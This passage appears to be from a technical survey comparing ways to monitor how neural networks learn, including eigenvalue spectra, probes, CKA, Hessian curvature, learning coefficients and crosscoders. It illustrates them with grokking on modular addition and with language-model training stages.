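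The choice of prompts may matter most. Suppose a trigger moves the hidden state 30 units but appears in only one of every 10,000 inputs. It adds a variance of about 0.09, which would be easy to miss if ordinary directions have variances of 1 or more. If half the inputs contained the trigger, it would add 225 and dominate the spectrum. But researchers can build a set of prompts like that only if they already know or can guess what triggers the behaviour.

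## How the method compares with other ways of watching a network learn

Leading eigenvalues describe how hidden states spread. Other methods examine what a classifier can read from those states, how the weights change, how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, or how the outputs move. Modular addition is a good test case for comparing these methods because researchers know how some networks solve it. The network has to add two numbers on a clock with $p$ positions, as Lee's networks did. With $p=53$, adding 50 and 10 gives 7.

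Researchers train the network on some of the $p^2$ possible pairs and test it on the rest. With suitable settings, it memorises the training pairs quickly, but test accuracy stays near chance for thousands of steps before climbing steeply. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

### Eigenvalues on modular addition

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the pairs for $p=97$. Every 200 steps, they computed the covariance of the last hidden state, which has 128 activations, over the same 512 training pairs. This added less than 1% overhead to training.

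The reported measure is the entropy of the eigenvalue shares divided by its maximum, $\ln 128$. Averaged over ten seeds, it fell from about 0.78 at the start to 0.609 when test accuracy reached 99%, around step 14,000. This corresponds to a drop in effective rank from about 44 to 19. Training accuracy had reached 100% by about step 500, so the spectrum kept changing through a long period when neither training nor test accuracy changed much.

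Neural collapse onto 97 equally spaced class means would have raised the effective rank towards 96. Instead it fell to 19, which makes more sense if the network builds its answer from a few waves around the circle of 97 classes, since each wave needs only two directions.

Truong and colleagues report an entropy threshold of 0.609, which is the average entropy at the moment of generalisation. Individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, and the run at 0.654 generalised before reaching the threshold, contrary to their claim that entropy dropped below it before generalisation in every run. Their average error of 4.1% in forecasting the time of generalisation is for forecasts made just before it happened, when predicting "now" would have been nearly perfect.

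A test of causation replaced each hidden state during training with 90% of itself plus 10% of another example's. This delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps. However, if the two examples are independent, the mixture's covariance is $(0.9^2+0.1^2)\Sigma = 0.82\,\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the original hidden states. The eigenvalue shares are therefore unchanged, so the intervention doesn't directly keep the entropy high. It also adds noise to the output layer's input, which could itself slow learning.

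The most useful result comes from a network without attention, trained with $p=41$, that failed to generalise. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, yet its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. A collapsing spectrum therefore doesn't show whether a network is about to generalise. Truong and colleagues suspect the architecture caused the failure, but other researchers have trained networks without attention that do generalise on modular addition, so the cause may be the training settings.

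### Classifiers trained on hidden states

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on frozen hidden states to predict a label. Its accuracy on new examples shows whether the label is easy to read from that layer. A probe can find a feature that explains little variance, such as the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks, which accounted for about 5% of the variance. It can't find a feature that nobody has labeled, and it doesn't show whether the network uses the features it does find. Each probe takes little compute to train, but every feature, layer and checkpoint needs its own.

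Comparing a probe with the network's own output layer shows whether test accuracy is poor because the hidden states don't contain the answer in a usable form or because the output layer reads them badly. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in a handwritten-digit network that seemed to generalise late. Probe accuracy fell during the plateau, so training was making the hidden states worse. The cause was an unusual training setup, with initial weights more than four times their normal size and only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Under standard training, both the delay and the damage disappeared. The leading eigenvalues might also have changed, but tracking them wouldn't have shown that the change was harmful.

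For modular addition with $p=113$ and two similar tasks, Chou and colleagues used a related measure called the critical dimension. They projected the hidden states onto random subspaces and found the smallest dimension at which a linear classifier could separate the classes at least half the time. A lower value means the classes are better separated. Depending on the task and architecture, 20% to 80% of the total drop in critical dimension on training examples came before test accuracy began to rise. On test examples, the share was 5% to 50%.

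Chou and colleagues conclude that the hidden states improve gradually and that the output layer fits the training examples too soon. The upper end of the range supports this, but at the lower end, 95% of the improvement on test examples came after test accuracy began rising, which looks much like a sudden change.

### Similarity between checkpoints

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two sets of hidden states arrange the same inputs. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the centred hidden states from two checkpoints, with one input per row. Then

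$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert},$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two arrangements match apart from rotation and overall scale. CKA needs no labels and costs about as much as a few covariance matrices. Unlike eigenvector overlaps, it also works between separate training runs, because it compares inputs and not individual activations.

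In the earlier example, variances of 6 and 3 changed places and the spectrum stayed identical. If the two features are the same at both checkpoints, CKA between the checkpoints is $36/45=0.8$, so it detects the exchange. But like the eigenvalues, CKA is biased towards high-variance features. If one feature has variance 100 and stays the same, while another has variance 10 and is replaced by an unrelated one, CKA is still 0.99.

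SVCCA, an older method, keeps the directions that hold 99% of the variance at each checkpoint. It then pairs directions across the two checkpoints to maximize their correlations, and averages those correlations. It ignores how much variance each kept direction holds, so it gives 1 in the first example, missing the exchange, and 0.5 in the second, clearly detecting the replacement.

On modular addition, I expect similarity to the final checkpoint to climb during the plateau, as the final solution forms, but I have no measurements to confirm this. The climb alone wouldn't show that the final solution generalises.

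### Spectra of weights and gradients

Computing a weight spectrum requires only a singular value decomposition of each matrix, with no inputs. The spectrum can therefore reflect a change that doesn't appear in the hidden states for the chosen inputs, such as a response to a rare trigger. However, it doesn't show how strongly real inputs activate each direction.

On modular addition, the effective rank of the weights seems to start falling later than the entropy of the hidden states. In a small network without attention, *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) found that the effective rank of the first layer's weights rose during memorisation, kept rising as test accuracy climbed, and began to fall only when test accuracy reached 95%. In Truong and colleagues' transformer, the hidden-state entropy fell throughout the plateau. The networks differ too much to tell whether hidden states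 generally compress before weights do.

The direction of change can also depend on the task. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) tracked the gap between the second and third eigenvalues for four modular operations, with three seeds each. This gap narrowed before generalisation, whereas on two language-like tasks a gap in the weight spectrum opened at generalisation. All 24 runs with weight decay in the study generalised late, compared with one of the 24 without it, so one could have predicted the outcome of 47 of the 48 runs from weight decay alone.

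Gradient spectra show the directions in which the current batch pushes the weights, so they can reveal learning before it has built up in the hidden states. They require labels and a backward pass, and are noisy when batches are small. In Liu and colleagues' batch-size study, gradient spectra showed the effect of one change to attention that barely moved the leading hidden-state eigenvalues.

### The curvature of the loss

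The largest Hessian eigenvalue shows whether the step size is close to making training unstable, which a hidden-state spectrum cannot show. Power iteration finds this eigenvalue without building the Hessian, because software can multiply the Hessian by a vector using a small multiple of the compute that a training step takes. The calculation needs labelled examples and does not show which features the network has learned.

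Rescaling a ReLU unit, as described earlier, also changes the curvature. Making the unit's output ten times larger makes the curvature along its outgoing weights a hundred times larger.

Researchers often record the Hessian's trace, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, instead of its largest eigenvalue. The Hutchinson estimator draws a vector $v$ whose entries are randomly $+1$ or $-1$ and computes $v^{\top}Hv$. The off-diagonal terms cancel on average, leaving the trace. The trace can rise while the largest eigenvalue falls, so results for one don't carry over to the other.

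*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) measured the trace in a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on addition modulo 53 from 100 random seeds. The trace peaked before test accuracy rose, then fell, and rose again after training and test accuracy had levelled off. How the largest eigenvalue changed in these runs is unknown.

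### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. Near a minimum, the weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the loss at the minimum fill some volume. When $\varepsilon$ is small, halving it divides that volume by about $2^c$, where $c$ is the coefficient.

If a network has two weights and the loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the settings with loss at most $\varepsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $c=1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$, the second weight can change freely, and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $c=1/2$. A lower coefficient means a more degenerate loss surface and, in this sense, a simpler solution.

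In theory, smooth changes of coordinates leave the coefficient the same, so rescaling a unit has no effect. In practice, researchers estimate it by taking many small random steps around the current weights $w^*$, favouring low loss and pulling the weights back towards $w^*$:

$$\hat c = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)]-L(w^*)\big).$$

Here $n$ is the sample size and $\beta$ sets how strongly the steps favour low loss. The pull depends on ordinary distance between weights, so the estimate isn't fully invariant to rescaling. It also requires labels and careful tuning, and it assumes the network is at a minimum, which is rarely true during training.

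In Cullen and colleagues' runs, the coefficient peaked before generalisation and then fell, much like the trace. The two diverged only after the accuracies levelled off, when the coefficient kept falling to a plateau while the trace rose. Cullen and colleagues interpret the coefficient's fall as a move from a complex, memorising solution to a simpler, generalising one.

Their formulas don't clearly predict the measured fall in the coefficient. For $K$ hidden units, they give a coefficient of at most $pK/2$ for memorising and $K(3p-1)/2$ for generalising. With their settings, this upper limit rises from 27,136 to 80,896. The formulas fit the measured fall only if the final network effectively uses fewer than about a third of its units. The memorising formula also holds the first layer's weights fixed, so the two formulas describe different sets of free weights.

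The coefficient can also track a single part of a network. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) measures it for each attention head in a small language model with two layers of eight heads, by varying only that head's weights. Clustering the 16 resulting curves by shape produced groups that matched what the heads did. Some attended to the previous token, some continued repeated patterns, and others memorised common sequences of tokens. Among the memorising heads, those with higher final coefficients had memorised more sequences, with an $r^2$ of about 0.8 in each layer.

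Two heads that continued repeated patterns had nearly the same coefficient on ordinary text but different coefficients on computer code. Wang and colleagues then removed each head's contribution to see which predictions worsened most, and found that the head with the higher coefficient on code mattered more for patterns with punctuation and special characters. The residual stream's covariance would mix the two heads, but a researcher could measure the spectrum of each head's output separately.

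### Principal components of the outputs

Principal component analysis can also treat each checkpoint as a single point. The researcher runs a fixed set of inputs through every checkpoint, joins each checkpoint's outputs into one long vector, and finds the main directions in which these vectors move during training. This takes only forward passes and no labels. Because the method uses only the outputs, it is unaffected by rescaling inside the network that leaves them unchanged, but it also misses any internal change that hasn't yet reached them.

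Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, combined this method with the local learning coefficient. In-context learning is a model's ability to improve its predictions by using earlier text. They trained a language model with about 3 million weights and divided its training into stages wherever the coefficient levelled off:

| Stage ends at step | Main thing learned | Change in loss | Change in coefficient |
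|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | Pairs of neighbouring tokens | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| 6,500 | Longer common sequences | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| 8,500 | Attending to the previous token | −0.18 | −1.6 |
| 17,000 | Continuing repeated patterns | −0.40 | +8.6 |
| 50,000 | Gradual convergence | −0.34 | +1.8 |

The path of the outputs had distinctive bends near steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to two of these boundaries. The first three components accounted for 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance. A random walk in a space with very many dimensions gives almost the same shares, so they are little evidence of a simple, orderly path. At evenly spaced steps, component $k$ of the random walk accounts for $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, or 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three, and its projections also curve and turn. The case for real stages therefore depends on the changes in behaviour and attention heads, and the language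 results come from a single seed.

On modular addition, the result would probably depend on which inputs are used. If they are all training pairs, the outputs should change quickly while the network memorises them and change little afterwards. Including test pairs should make the path of the outputs turn again as the network generalises.

### Sparse features matched across checkpoints

A crosscoder tries to describe the hidden states of many checkpoints with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active for any token. If $h_t$ is the hidden state at checkpoint $t$, it computes

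$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_t E_th_t+b\Big), \qquad \hat h_t = D_tf+d_t.$$

Training adjusts the matrices $E_t$ and $D_t$ so that each $\hat h_t$ is close to $h_t$ while most entries of $f$ are zero. A feature has the same position in $f$ at every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own direction for it, given by a column of $D_t$. The length of that column indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. Researchers can name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

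In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tracked features across 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using a middle layer of each. Some features existed in the untrained network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the previous token appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000, while those that recognise repeated patterns appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The two models share a training schedule, which may partly explain why most features began to form at about the same step in both.

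Most features' directions after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to their directions before it. An eigenvalue trajectory can't show this rotation. Li and colleagues' effective rank changes early in Pythia's training, but it doesn't show which features are forming.

Ge and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the model's answers. On three tasks, including choosing the right verb in phrases like "The teachers near the desk are", they ranked features by their estimated effect on the answer. Removing the top few tens of features disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only a few tens largely restored it. They also trained linear probes to detect when each feature was active. Probe error fell as the feature's column grew longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

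The main drawback of crosscoders is their size, which grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. With 98,304 features, 768 activations and 32 checkpoints, the crosscoder for Pythia-160M has about 4.8 billion weights, thirty times as many as the model itself. Like eigenvalues, crosscoders can also miss a low-variance feature that the model's output depends on, because they are trained to minimise squared error.

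On modular addition, a crosscoder might find features for individual waves that strengthen during the plateau. It might also split each wave into many features, because a wave is active for almost every input and crosscoders favour features that are rarely active.

### Progress measures from a known circuit

If researchers have already worked out how a network solves a task, they can measure how much of that solution is present at each checkpoint. As Truong and colleagues recount, Nanda and colleagues did the groundwork for modular addition in 2023. Their one-layer transformer turned each number into waves and combined them with trigonometric identities such as

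$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y.$$

With $x=2\pi ka/p$ and $y=2\pi kb/p$, this gives a wave that depends only on $a+b$. Adding waves of several frequencies $k$ makes the correct answer score highest. A progress measure can track how much of the network's activity consists of these waves.

Truong and colleagues used a simple version that starts from the eigenvectors. They took the ten leading directions of the hidden-state covariance, found the wave that correlated best with each, and averaged the correlations to measure alignment. Alignment rose from 0.12 to about 0.25 during the first 200 steps, while the network was memorising, and reached 0.62 when it generalised. Its correlation with entropy averaged −0.82 over five seeds, though any two quantities that drift steadily will correlate.

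In the network that never generalised, entropy collapsed, but the network's best correlation with any wave stayed near 0.05. Checking what the leading directions represent therefore distinguished this network from one that generalised, which the eigenvalues alone could not do.

Interpretable measures are difficult to build because researchers must first reverse engineer the circuit. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) also calls such measures "often cumbersome to compute". A measure built for one solution will fail on a network that solves the task in another way. For ordinary language, no complete circuit exists to measure against.

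### Several methods on the same run

A proper comparison runs the methods on the same network, and such comparisons have seldom included hidden-state eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues compared the local learning coefficient with the trace and rank of the Hessian and with the effects of removing heads. The trace showed some of the same stage boundaries as the coefficient, but not the one at step 6,500, and it kept rising after the coefficient had almost levelled off. Their estimates of the rank were too unreliable to interpret. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) compares weight spectra with the size and entropy of the weights, the sparsity of activations, and the effect of deleting a tenth of the weights. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) records weight norms and outputs on modular addition with and without weight decay.

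Truong and colleagues come closest to the missing comparison. They recorded hidden-state entropy alongside weight norm in one set of runs, and alongside alignment with waves in another. But they report only a summary of the spectrum, so it isn't clear how $\lambda_1$ changed. We also can't tell whether entropy fell before or after the learning coefficient peaked, because the measurements come from different networks. One of their runs takes about five minutes on a single graphics card, so a study that applied most of these methods to the same checkpoints would be practical.

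### Choosing a first measurement

In the table, "rescaling" means changing the scale of one ReLU unit without changing the network's function. For language models, the label is the next token.

| Method | Labels needed | Cost | Affected by rescaling | Link to named features | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading eigenvalues | No | Low | Yes | None without inspecting eigenvectors | Weak; deleting leading directions often changes little |
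| Linear probes | Yes | Low per feature | Little, depending on the penalty used | Direct | None without an intervention |
| CKA and SVCCA | No | Low | CKA yes, SVCCA less | None | None |
| Weight spectra | No | Low | Yes | Indirect | Possible by deleting singular directions |
| Gradient spectra | Yes | Moderate | Yes | Indirect | None |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Yes | Moderate | Yes | None | Direct for training stability only |
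| Local learning coefficient | Yes | Moderate to high, with tuning | Not in theory | Through individual heads and datasets | Supported by removing heads |
| Principal components of outputs | No | Low | No | Indirect | None |
| Crosscoders | No | Very high | Yes | Direct, after reading examples | Good on simple tasks |
| Circuit progress measures | Depends on the measure | Low once the circuit is known, very high before | Depends on the measure | Direct | Strong if researchers test the circuit by deletion |

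Leading eigenvalues are a sensible first measurement when there are many layers and checkpoints to search, no labels, and no particular feature in mind. They need little compute and can show where and when the hidden states reorganise or collapse, so a researcher can then train probes or a crosscoder on just those checkpoints. A probe is a better starting point when the researcher already knows which feature matters. The loss and the largest Hessian eigenvalue are better for detecting unstable training, and Jacobian coupling is better for studying how neighbouring transformer blocks work together.
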